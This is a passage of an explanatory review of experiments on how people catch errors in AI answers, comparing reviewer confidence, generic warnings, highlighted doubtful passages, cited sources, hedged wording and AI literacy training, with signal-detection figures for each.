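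Confidence is probably more informative if reviewers state it before they see the AI's answer, because the answer's length and tone can't have affected it yet. But this is confidence in their own judgement, and it may no longer apply if the AI changes their mind. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, a study of doctors classifying heart sounds, asked one group for their confidence before and after the AI's recommendation, which makes it possible to see how much the advice changed it.

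Asking people how confident they are may make them less likely to decline a question. In Study 2, the only one of Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments that asked for confidence, people without AI or pay declined 17% of the questions, compared with 32% to 44% in the other experiments. The researchers suspect that the request encouraged guessing. Reviewers who must rate their confidence in every verdict might likewise give verdicts they would otherwise have withheld.

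The best way to find out whether a particular reviewer's confidence is informative is to test whether their more confident verdicts are right more often. This requires many answers whose quality is already known, which can be planted in the reviewer's normal work. With 20 mistakes among 100 verdicts, an AUC of 0.62 has a margin of error of about ±0.13. That range includes 0.5, which is chance level, so the reviewer's confidence could still be useless. Without such a record, a supervisor would probably do better to choose which verdicts to recheck by how much harm an error would cause than by how confident the reviewer was.

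## Does a general warning that the AI can be wrong help?

A general warning can help people catch a few more errors, but the benefit depends on the task. In the experiment with the clearest benefit, when every answer carried a notice, people caught 32% of subtle errors instead of 25%, and 57% of glaring ones instead of 48%. The notice did not make them more likely to doubt true answers. In a trial with medical students, the notice that ChatGPT displays had no measurable effect, but that trial contained no clear errors to catch.

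A general warning is the same for every answer, so by itself it can only make people warier, which lowers their criterion for calling an answer wrong. It can raise their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell wrong answers from right ones, only if it also gets them to read more closely or look things up. Some of the best-known studies did not include both clearly right and clearly wrong answers, so their results can't be used to separate the two effects.

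### Medical students and the standard notice

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 fourth-year medical students three written cases, each with a choice of two diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, supporting the other, and could then switch. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

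Students changed 15.9% of their diagnoses with the notice and 15.3% without it (odds ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59).

The title's claim that such warnings "fail" goes further than this result. The trial found no sign that the warning made students warier, but it can't show whether the warning made them better at spotting mistakes. The researchers wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so the feedback was never clearly wrong, and whether a student switched diagnoses didn't show whether they had caught or missed an error. A warning could therefore have made students much better at spotting mistakes without changing how often they switched.

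The students also had little trust in ChatGPT to begin with. Kıyak and colleagues found that students gave its advice an average weight of 0.15, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully), compared with an average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. They suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that a further caution could hardly reduce it. The comparison with earlier research is a little shaky. A student choosing between two diagnoses either switches or doesn't, so the average weight is just the share of diagnoses changed, whereas someone half persuaded about a numerical estimate can move halfway. Still, students switched only 15% of the time, so a warning could not have lowered that rate by much.

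The result is also imprecise. Given the 15.3% switching rate without the notice, the confidence interval implies a rate with the notice of between roughly 8% and 32%. The range for the group average is probably somewhat narrower, because the odds ratio comes from a model that allows for differences between students. The notice could have substantially raised or lowered the switching rate without this trial detecting it.

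One result weakly suggests that the notice had an effect. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60% of those who saw the notice tended to explain why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51% of those who didn't see it. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), and some of the explanations may have been poor.

Perhaps the notice has little effect because most people already know that AI can be wrong. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found that awareness of AI mistakes was high. Many respondents also said they checked AI output, for example against other online sources, although Yazan and colleagues' browser records showed that people's reports of their own checking are not very reliable. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large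 language models among healthcare students* found that 75% of healthcare students in Saudi Arabia acknowledged that language models may produce incorrect information, and 72% said they would not trust it blindly. If most users already know that AI makes mistakes, a notice can help them only as a reminder.

### Warnings that improved judgement

A reminder can help. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each of 54 general questions: a true one, one with subtle fabrications and one with glaring ones. In one set, a colour was white in the true answer, pale violet in the subtle version and neon green in the glaring version, which added that space agencies were keeping this secret.

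Each of 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 answers, six of each kind, on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of them saw the warning "The responses may contain inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" with every answer.

If a rating of 1 or 2 counts as catching an error, people caught 25.3% of the subtle errors without the warning and 31.8% with it. They caught 48.4% of the glaring errors without it and 57.4% with it. The average rating of the true answers was almost the same in both groups, at 3.98 without the warning and 4.00 with it, so people became more sensitive to errors, not just warier. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, as these ratings suggest, d′ rose by about 0.2 for both kinds of error.

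Each participant saw 12 false answers. On average, people caught 4.4 without the warning and 5.3 with it, so those who were warned still missed more than half.

The warning was probably more effective in this experiment than it would be in everyday use. Nahar and colleagues asked people to rate the accuracy of every answer, which already directs attention to mistakes. Two thirds of the answers were false, so the warning suited them far better than it would suit a current chatbot's answers. People who saw the warning clicked "dislike" on more of the false answers, but they were about as likely to "like" or share them as people who didn't see it.

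A smaller experiment with 208 Korean adults, *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation Acceptance* (2025), found much the same pattern. Telling people about AI hallucination reduced their acceptance of false statements by 0.45 standard deviations, with no measurable drop in their acceptance of true ones. The warning worked better for people who like effortful thinking. This fits the idea that warnings help people tell true statements from false ones by getting them to think harder, and suggests that warnings help least when readers are in a hurry or unwilling to make the effort.

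### One disclaimer, two tasks

A warning's effect on sensitivity may also depend on whether a closer look can reveal the error. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested the same disclaimer, along with two other aids, on two very different tasks. The researchers recruited 400 people online to answer two hard logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. Participants first answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared both good and bad advice and chose at random which to show.

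In the disclaimer group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it because the model might not know the full context. The table compares this group with people who saw the advice without the reminder, and covers only cases where a person's first answer differed from the AI's. For the jars, advice counts as wrong if following it would not have brought the person closer to the true number. The rates for the jars also depend on how far a person must move towards the advice to count as following it.

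| Task | Catch rate, plain advice | Catch rate, disclaimer | False-alarm rate, plain advice | False-alarm rate, disclaimer | d′, plain advice | d′, disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 44% | 56% | 34% | 29% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Jars, any movement counts as following | 15% | 22% | 9% | 9% | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jars, moving more than halfway counts | 39% | 47% | 20% | 26% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
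| Jars, only near-complete adoption counts | 68% | 79% | 53% | 61% | 0.4 | 0.5 |

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer caught more errors and rejected right advice slightly less often, so their sensitivity rose. Bo and colleagues summarise reliance by dividing the rate at which people followed right advice by the rate at which they followed wrong advice. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04) and was the only aid with a statistically significant effect. Of the other two aids, highlighting uncertain words produced a catch rate of 62% but a false-alarm rate of 48%, and advice that left readers to work out the final answer produced a catch rate of 63% but a false-alarm rate of 42%.

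This is weak evidence that a disclaimer beats more elaborate aids. Each group received wrong advice on the logic questions only about 100 times, so a 12-point gain in the catch rate is about a dozen decisions. The researchers tested three aids on several measures, and with that many comparisons a p-value of 0.04 can easily occur by chance. Final scores on the logic questions did not differ measurably between the groups.

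In the jar task, none of the differences in the ratio was statistically significant. If following the AI means moving more than halfway to its answer, the disclaimer's effect was almost entirely a shift in the criterion, meaning that people became more willing to reject answers whether they were right or wrong. The catch rate and the false-alarm rate both rose, and d′ stayed at 0.6. The results may differ between the tasks because a second look can expose a flaw in an argument but can't show how many beans are hidden behind others.

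With a more accurate AI, a shift in the criterion would add many more false alarms than caught errors. Suppose an AI is wrong 10% of the time, and a warning raises the catch rate by 8 points and the false-alarm rate by 6 points, as in that row of the table. In every 1,000 answers, reviewers would catch 8 more errors but reject 54 more right answers. A warning that worked like the one in Nahar and colleagues' experiment would catch between 6 and 9 more errors and add few or no false alarms.

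On the logic questions, the disclaimer also seems to have made people's confidence a slightly better sign of whether their answer was right. In the disclaimer group only, people who switched to the AI's answer gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

### Less trust in AI, but the same beliefs

People can become more sceptical of AI in general and still believe what it tells them. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people read a misleading article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. ChatGPT wrote the article and the researchers edited it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they agreed with statements about the theory and how much they trusted AI-generated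 information.

The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups. ChatGPT's standard notice, placed after the article, had no measurable effect on trust in AI or agreement with the article's position. Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI can reproduce human biases and make false claims. They trusted AI less than those who saw no warning, but agreed with the article's position about as much.

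For the second experiment, with 620 people, the researchers used an article with seven misleading arguments that included made-up experts and statistics. The warning was longer and mentioned this kind of fabrication. It again lowered trust, but its effect on agreement was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.25, p = 0.07). Another group read the article and were then told that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading. This correction reduced agreement significantly (d = 0.36). Among people who got both the warning and the correction, agreement was not measurably higher than among people who had never seen the misleading arguments.

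Spearing and colleagues conclude that the warning was largely ineffective by itself and that the correction worked, but the effects of the two did not differ significantly. The warning and correction together also reduced agreement more than the correction alone (p = 0.047), so the long warning probably did some good. The standard notice looks less promising. In the first experiment, the data were nearly six times as likely if the notice had no effect on agreement as if it had one.

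Nobody in these experiments read an accurate AI article about the theory, so the results can't be used to distinguish sensitivity to errors from general wariness. Agreement with a tax policy is also a poor measure of error detection, since a reader could realise that a professor was invented and still favour tax cuts. More usefully, the experiments found that trust in AI fell without a matching change in what people believed. Spearing and colleagues suggest that readers knew too little economics to find the flaws in the arguments. If so, general distrust would not have helped them identify which claims to reject.

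### Naming the AI's weak points

A warning can name the kinds of task an AI does badly without singling out any one answer. Researchers at Boston University told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then gave them related tasks to do with it. According to Scientific American, the warning made students significantly more likely to verify the source summaries. It had no significant effect on the mathematics tasks, where students rarely checked the answers.

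Some students told the researchers that they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities. Others blamed the time limits, which imitated workplace deadlines. Chi B. Vu, one of the researchers, concluded that the message was "overridden by competing pressures" and by trust in AI for certain tasks, rather than simply ignored.

The effort of checking may also be part of the explanation. A student who has the source can check a summary against it, but checking a difficult calculation may mean redoing it.

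These results measure how often students checked, not how often they caught errors. The warning clearly made students warier of source summaries, but we don't know whether it made them better at telling good summaries from bad ones. Such a warning also needs updating as models improve, or it will lead people to check work that the AI now does well.

### Telling people how often the AI is right

The standard notice doesn't include how often the AI makes mistakes. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of telling people an AI adviser's overall accuracy. Participants read transcripts from the 1950s American game show *To Tell the Truth*, in which three contestants all claim to be the same person and two of them are lying. They earned money for picking out the real one. After guessing for each of five transcripts, they saw the AI's guesses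 and could change their own.

The researchers built three advisers from GPT-4's guesses. The advisers were right on one, two or three of the five transcripts (20%, 40% or 60%). Each participant had one adviser, and only some participants learned how accurate it was.

| Adviser's accuracy | Final guesses when people did not know the accuracy | Final guesses when people knew it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Significantly worse than their own first guesses | No drop |
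| 40% | Slightly worse, but possibly by chance | No improvement |
| 60% | Significantly better | Significantly better |

People who did not know how accurate the AI was expected it to be better at spotting liars than the two weaker advisers were. Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the excessive reliance on those advisers entirely to this overestimate. The best adviser was about as accurate as people expected, so disclosing its accuracy made little difference.

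Like a general warning, an overall accuracy figure doesn't show which guesses are wrong, but it can help people decide how readily to follow an adviser. A random guess among three contestants is right a third of the time, so anyone who knows that an adviser is right 20% of the time should stop following it. Disclosing accuracy in this experiment therefore seems to have helped by making people wary when they had reason to be, with no sign that they got better at telling the adviser's right guesses from its wrong ones.

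The transcripts differed between advisers, and people working without advice did worse than chance on the worst adviser's transcripts. This makes it hard to compare the advisers with each other. It doesn't undermine the finding about disclosure, because people who knew an adviser's accuracy saw the same transcripts as people who didn't.

An honest accuracy figure would be harder to give users of a general chatbot. A model that is right 98% of the time on common questions might be right only half the time on obscure ones, and someone who relied on the first number would check the obscure answers too little. Lijo's AI reviewer made this kind of mistake when given an error rate that was too low. An accuracy figure seems more practical for a tool that does one job, such as reading invoices, where the employer can measure the error rate on its own documents.

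### How weak is the evidence for warnings?

In their 2026 review, Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings are among the easiest remedies for an organisation to adopt but have the weakest and most mixed effects. It is fair to call the effects mixed, but the evidence that they are the weakest is less solid, because only three of the 18 studies in the review's main table tested a general warning or disclaimer.

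The first of the three, Kıyak and colleagues' trial, had no clear errors to catch, and the second, Spearing and colleagues' work, had no accurate AI article for comparison. In the third, Bo and colleagues' experiment, the disclaimer did better than two more elaborate aids on the logic questions. It changed people's behaviour on those questions but did not significantly lower their ratings of the advice's accuracy. Blanchard and colleagues nonetheless cite the experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour.

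The review also leaves out the two experiments, one by Nahar and colleagues and one with Korean adults, in which a warning reduced belief in false answers without reducing belief in true ones. With them included, there is reasonable evidence that a general warning slightly improves people's ability to tell true answers from false ones when they judge short answers one at a time. There is still little evidence that it helps people who are busy with another task or lack the knowledge to find the error.

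Blanchard and colleagues have better evidence for advising organisations not to assume that a warning will make people check an answer. Even in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the warning missed about two thirds of the subtle errors. The review considers it more promising to tell people where a particular system tends to fail, though it acknowledges the evidence for this is limited too.

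### Whether to keep the notice

The best argument for keeping a general warning is that it is true and has little downside. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the disclaimer did not take significantly longer to deal with the advice, although they rated it as less helpful. A warning also partly counters advertising. Blanchard and colleagues point out that organisations that post a disclaimer usually promote the same system as reliable, which can undo the scepticism the disclaimer is meant to create.

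Bo and colleagues expect disclaimers to work best for new users and for tools that people use only occasionally, such as a tutoring chatbot. They cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer made students less likely to rely on incorrect guidance. Their expectation is plausible, since the minority who don't yet know that AI makes things up can learn it from a disclaimer. But none of these experiments compared new users with experienced ones.

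Regular users may stop noticing the warning, a problem hospital staff call alarm fatigue. The typical participant finished Nahar and colleagues' survey in about 16 minutes and Bo and colleagues' in about 10, so neither experiment tested what happens after a year of seeing the same line under every reply. Fatigue could also get worse as AI improves, because the warning will be relevant less often. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording or showing the disclaimer only where errors are especially likely, which would make it more like a flag.

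O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, reports that companies have removed medical disclaimers from their chatbots' answers. Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the research behind the article, thinks companies may be trying to win users' trust as they compete for customers. This is a guess about their motives, and they may also believe that better models need fewer disclaimers.

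Pataranutaporn also objects that when companies leave users to judge the advice, they free themselves from the duty to get it right. But the objection applies equally to a notice that tells users to check important information, and such a notice may not protect the company much. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 2024 Canadian ruling that held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

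None of these experiments tested a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor, and such a statement is more about the chatbot's role than its error rate. If it works about as well as the warning in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, removing it would lead people to miss another six to nine of every 100 false answers. For health advice, that seems reason enough to keep a sentence that is so easy to display.

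## Do warnings about particular answers or passages help?

A flag warns that a particular answer or passage seems more likely than the rest to be wrong. Flags can help more than general warnings, but only if they mark the actual errors. In an experiment with an AI search tool, highlighting doubtful numbers raised the share of people who got a hard question right from 26% to more than 50%, but the researchers had arranged for the highlights to fall mostly on mistakes. If flags miss most errors, reviewers could catch fewer than they would without flags.

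### How a flag is made

The simplest flags use the model's own confidence. Developers can ask the model to rate its confidence or read the probability it assigned to each word or number as it wrote. If a model gave "47" a probability of only 35% when it wrote that a car has 47 cubic feet of cargo space, the software can highlight the number. But a low probability may only mean that there were several equally good ways to phrase the same point.

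Another method, described in the overview in *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is to ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. If ten attempts produce six different dates, the date is doubtful. This method misses errors that the model makes every time. *SpanUQ* (2026), which estimates doubt from a model's internal activity, notes that measured doubt is lowest when a model repeats the same false claim in every attempt.

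A flag can also come from an outside checker, often a second AI model, that compares the answer with a reference text. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), such a checker marked at least part of 7,542 of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as errors, or 74.9%. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of the 2,524 misses to mistakes by the human labellers. Excluding those mislabelled passages, the checker found about 89% of the errors, if GPT-5.4 was right about the misses and the remaining labels were correct. The checker's marks were often imprecise. When it marked too much text, it included 23 extra words on average.

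### When a flag helps and when it hurts

Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 100 of which are wrong, and reviewers without flags catch 40 of the errors. A new flag then marks 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. Reviewers check flagged answers closely and catch 80% of the errors among them, but they check the rest less carefully and catch only 10% of the errors there. They catch 48 of the 60 flagged errors and 4 of the 40 unflagged ones, or 52 in total.

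If the flag marks only 30% of the wrong answers, reviewers catch 24 of the 30 flagged errors and 7 of the 70 unflagged ones. That makes 31, fewer than with no flag. In general,

catch rate = s × f + (1 − s) × u,

where s is the share of wrong answers that the flag marks, f is the catch rate for flagged errors and u is the catch rate for unflagged errors. With f at 80% and u at 10%, the flag has to mark at least 43% of the wrong answers to match the 40 errors that reviewers catch without it.

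| Flag | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 40 |
| Marks 60% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 60 | 90 | 52 |
| Marks 30% of wrong and 10% of right answers | 30 | 90 | 31 |
| Marks 15% of all answers at random | 15 | 135 | About 20 |

The last row shows why a flag has to mark wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. The random flag marks 150 answers, as many as the best flag in the table, but only 15 of them are wrong. A random flag could cover more errors by marking nearly every answer, but reviewers would then have to check nearly every answer carefully, which they could do without a flag.

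The result also depends on how much less carefully reviewers check unflagged answers. If they still caught 40% of unflagged errors, even the flag that marks 30% of wrong answers would raise the total to 52. They would need to catch about 23% of unflagged errors to match their total without the flag.

Flags based on a model's probabilities may be too weak to help reviewers who relax as much as those in the example. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, such probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. In the simplest signal-detection model, flags with that AUC that mark 10% of right answers would also mark about 37% to 42% of wrong ones. Reviewers in the example would catch 36 to 40 errors, no more than without flags. Flags based on current models could be better or worse.

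### Highlighted numbers in AI search

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had people choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business. The right choice was the car with more cargo space relative to its length.

In the first experiment, 90 people used either an AI search tool or an ordinary search engine. Those with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 minutes for those with the search engine. Both groups did well on four easy comparisons. On a fifth, the AI tool tended to give the wrong cargo space for one car, and 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users. Nobody who received a wrong figure asked about it again.

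The second experiment tested highlighting on 120 people, all of whom used an AI tool built on GPT-3. One group saw plain text. Another saw red highlights on measurements to which the model had given a probability of 50% or less. A third saw the red highlights plus green ones on all other measurements. On the hard comparison, 26% of people chose correctly with plain text, 53% with red highlights and 58% with red and green. Accuracy on two easy comparisons was similar in all groups.

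The highlights seem to have worked by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among people whose first question covered the whole comparison, only 2 of 19 in the plain-text group asked a meaningful follow-up, even when the tool was wrong. In the groups with highlights, 5 of 24 asked one when the answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong.

However, the highlights were more useful in this experiment than they would be in a real product. The researchers gave the model the true measurements in advance for everything except the first question of the hard comparison. The red highlights therefore fell mostly on wrong numbers, and people could get the right ones by asking the same tool again. In ordinary use, a model that gets a fact wrong may well repeat the mistake. The experiment also had no comparison designed to highlight a false number in green, so it can't show how many people such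 a highlight would mislead. It is good evidence that people act on an accurate flag when a quick check can show whether the answer is right.

Less accurate highlights can act more like a general warning. When Bo and colleagues highlighted uncertain words in advice on logic questions, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate both rose. The probability a model gives a word is only a rough guide to whether a reviewer needs to fix it. Spatharioti and colleagues cite earlier research with programmers, in which highlighting code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting code to which the model had given a low probability.

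When a long reply contains many doubtful passages, highlights alone don't show which matter most or what to do about them. Mei and colleagues built a system that ranks these passages, explains why each is doubtful and suggests what to do about it. In a test, 18 people with limited time to verify long replies worked more efficiently with this system than with plain confidence cues.

### A traffic light for physicians

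Qazi, Ali and colleagues measured the effect of faulty AI advice on physicians in an earlier trial in Pakistan. They tested a possible remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026). They asked 72 physicians with training in AI to assess six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors in the advice for three of the cases.

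A randomly chosen control group saw the advice alone. The other physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage and a traffic-light colour for each piece of advice. According to the trial's registration, which ClinicalTrials.Veeva lists under the same title, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the advice, and the software averaged the ratings. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three ratings were 100%.

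Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with faulty advice, it was about 15 points on those cases. The average includes the three cases with correct advice, so it reflects any harm from physicians becoming too wary of good advice. But the score combines several parts of a physician's reasoning, so it doesn't show how often physicians caught faulty advice. The trial also can't separate the effects of the colours and the overall accuracy figure, because physicians saw either both or neither.

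The colours probably matched the planted errors more closely than they would match real ones. GPT-5.1 was one of the three models rating the advice, but the researchers created the errors it had to spot. A model is more likely to be confident in its own mistakes, and the other two models may share those mistakes if they were trained on similar material. Averaging the three ratings can correct for one overconfident model, but not for an error that all three make.

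Errors were also far more common in the trial than they should be in practice. Suppose a red light appears on 80% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice. If half of the advice is wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red lights mark wrong advice. If 5% is wrong, only about 17% do, and physicians might learn to ignore the lights. The trial gives good reason to test the signals in ordinary clinics, with mistakes the AI makes by itself, but it can't show how large the benefit would be there.

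### Sources, explanations and contradictions

An answer can also come with material that helps a reader judge it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The answers included an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity produced the material.

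| What came with the answer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 32.8% | −0.3 |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 21.8% | −0.2 |
| Sources | 31.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% | 20.1% | 0.1 |

Without extra material, people rejected right answers more often than wrong ones. This reflects the choice of questions, because fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered each question correctly.

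Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more willing to accept right answers and less willing to accept wrong ones, and the difference between these effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002).

A language model can write a fluent explanation for a false answer as easily as for a true one, so explanations often do little to help people tell which answers are true. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that an explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. A good source provides separate evidence that will contradict a wrong answer. A link to the source also makes checking quicker, so people should check more often if they weigh the effort against the likely benefit.

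These advantages depend on the quality of the sources. The links in this experiment all led to real pages on the topic, and most of the information there was accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that poor sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and only 45 opened at least one for each of the four answers that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. Those who opened a source still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have been more likely to do so.

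Links to sources also made people more confident when Theta was wrong. When its answers came without an explanation, average confidence on these questions was 4.9 on a 7-point scale without links and 5.4 with them. People who see links may therefore make fewer mistakes but be more confident in the ones they still make.

For three of the 12 questions, the explanation of the wrong answer contradicted itself, which could warn readers of the error. One answer included the claim that Brazil had more than two thirds of South America's population, but also gave figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put Brazil's share at roughly half. People caught 30.3% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 16.7% of those with consistent ones.

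A contradiction helps because a reader can find it without looking anything up. But the researchers did not add these contradictions themselves, and with only three questions, those wrong answers may have been easier to spot for other reasons. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so it is unknown whether a slip in the explanation would also lead people to reject a right answer. Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions, which readers could then check for themselves.

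Explanations may be more useful to experts. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports that physicians judging radiology cases were better at correcting the AI's mistakes when it explained its reasoning. Physicians can check each step against the case, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants mostly lacked the knowledge to find fault with an explanation. The comparison is imperfect because prompting the model to reason step by step also made its diagnoses 5 percentage points more accurate, but the researchers' further checks supported the effect of the explanations.

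Whether to show sources alone or with an explanation depends on how often the AI is wrong. At the rates in the table, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, people shown only sources will catch about 9 more errors than people shown both, but will reject about 58 more right answers. Sources alone are better only if missing an error does more than about six and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. These rates were measured with an AI that was wrong half the time, and people would probably reject fewer answers from a more accurate one.

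### Hedged answers and unmarked ones

A flag can also be part of the answer's wording. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, tested hedges on 404 people in September 2023. Participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources. Three groups saw answers from an AI search engine, and half of those answers were wrong. A fourth group had no AI. In two of the AI groups, half of the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or in an impersonal form ("It's not clear, but…").

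The researchers chose at random which questions got a hedge, so hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong.

| Answers | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.8 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.3 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.3 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.2 |
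| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.9 |

Within each group, people caught more errors in hedged answers but also rejected more right ones, and d′ did not rise, so the hedge made people warier of an answer without helping them judge it. This wariness raised overall accuracy because half of the answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges answered 72.8% of all questions correctly, compared with 63.9% of people who saw no hedges, though people without AI did about as well, at 74.2%. If only 10% of answers were wrong, adding an impersonal hedge to 1,000 answers would lead people to catch about 15 more errors and reject about 105 more right answers.

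In answers without a hedge, people who sometimes saw hedges caught at least as many errors as people who never saw any. They did not seem to treat a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was safe, whereas in the worked example the catch rate for unflagged errors fell from 40% to 10%. But the study covered a single session in which half of the answers carried a hedge. People who use a tool for months and see a flag on one answer in 20 may come to treat the other 19 as checked.

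*SpanUQ* warns of this danger and recommends that interfaces tell users that low measured uncertainty does not guarantee a correct answer. It also advises against visual designs that imply someone has checked the unflagged text. Green highlights and green lights seem risky because they could make a false claim look verified if the model repeats it every time.

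## Does training help?

Training seems most useful when it shows people where a particular AI system goes wrong. In a small test of this, 18 of 20 people became better at predicting which questions a language model would get wrong. General lessons about AI seem less useful. Estonian pupils who spent about four minutes reading such a lesson rejected 37% of ChatGPT's right answers, compared with 19% for pupils who read only a short introduction. The lesson had no clear effect on how many wrong answers they accepted.

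Researchers have tested at least four kinds of training. General lessons explain how AI works and why it makes mistakes, which may make people more suspicious of its answers. Practice in prompting is meant to help people get better answers, leaving fewer errors to catch. Teaching people about a model's weak spots shows them which answers to suspect. Practice with feedback could make them better at judging whether an answer is right.

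Few of these studies measured how often people caught errors, and some had no untrained group for comparison. Qazi and colleagues' first trial in Pakistan also had no untrained group, because every physician in it had taken a 20-hour course on AI.

### General lessons about AI

The largest trial, *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* (Ayre, Taba and colleagues, 2025), tested whether a lesson changes what people plan to ask a chatbot. It recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education, and analysed results from 592 of them. One group watched an animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images, and a third saw neither. Participants then rated how likely they would be to use ChatGPT in seven situations. The researchers classed three of these as riskier: asking for advice about a specific treatment,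 what a blood test result means, and whether symptoms call for a doctor.

| Average score | Animation | Images | No lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to ask riskier questions (1 to 5) | 2.42 | 2.69 | 3.12 |
| Intention to ask lower-risk questions (1 to 5) | 3.94 | 3.90 | 3.89 |
| Knowledge of ChatGPT (0 to 5) | 4.13 | 3.7 | 3.14 |
| Trust in ChatGPT (1 to 5) | 2.58 | 2.84 | 3.17 |

The lessons reduced people's general trust in ChatGPT and made them less willing to ask it riskier questions, but not other questions. This is better than making people wary of all questions, but it is also what the lessons told them to do, so the trial mainly shows that they understood the message and could apply it to examples straight afterwards.

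No one in the trial saw an answer from ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the lessons help people catch errors. Someone who takes a blood test result to a doctor instead of a chatbot avoids the chatbot's mistakes, which may help more than getting better at catching them. But Ayre and colleagues acknowledge that people may not act on their intentions. The advice also dates quickly. The team and its community partners wrote the key messages between November 2023 and May 2024, and a list of questions that were risky to ask then may be too cautious for current models.

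Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, measured how people handled wrong answers. They gave 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school eight maths puzzles, each with a real answer from ChatGPT. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Beforehand, a randomly chosen group read a text about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, with screenshots of its mistakes. The others read only the general introduction.

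| | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only | 44% | 19% | 0.7 |
| Full lesson | 51% | 37% | 0.4 |

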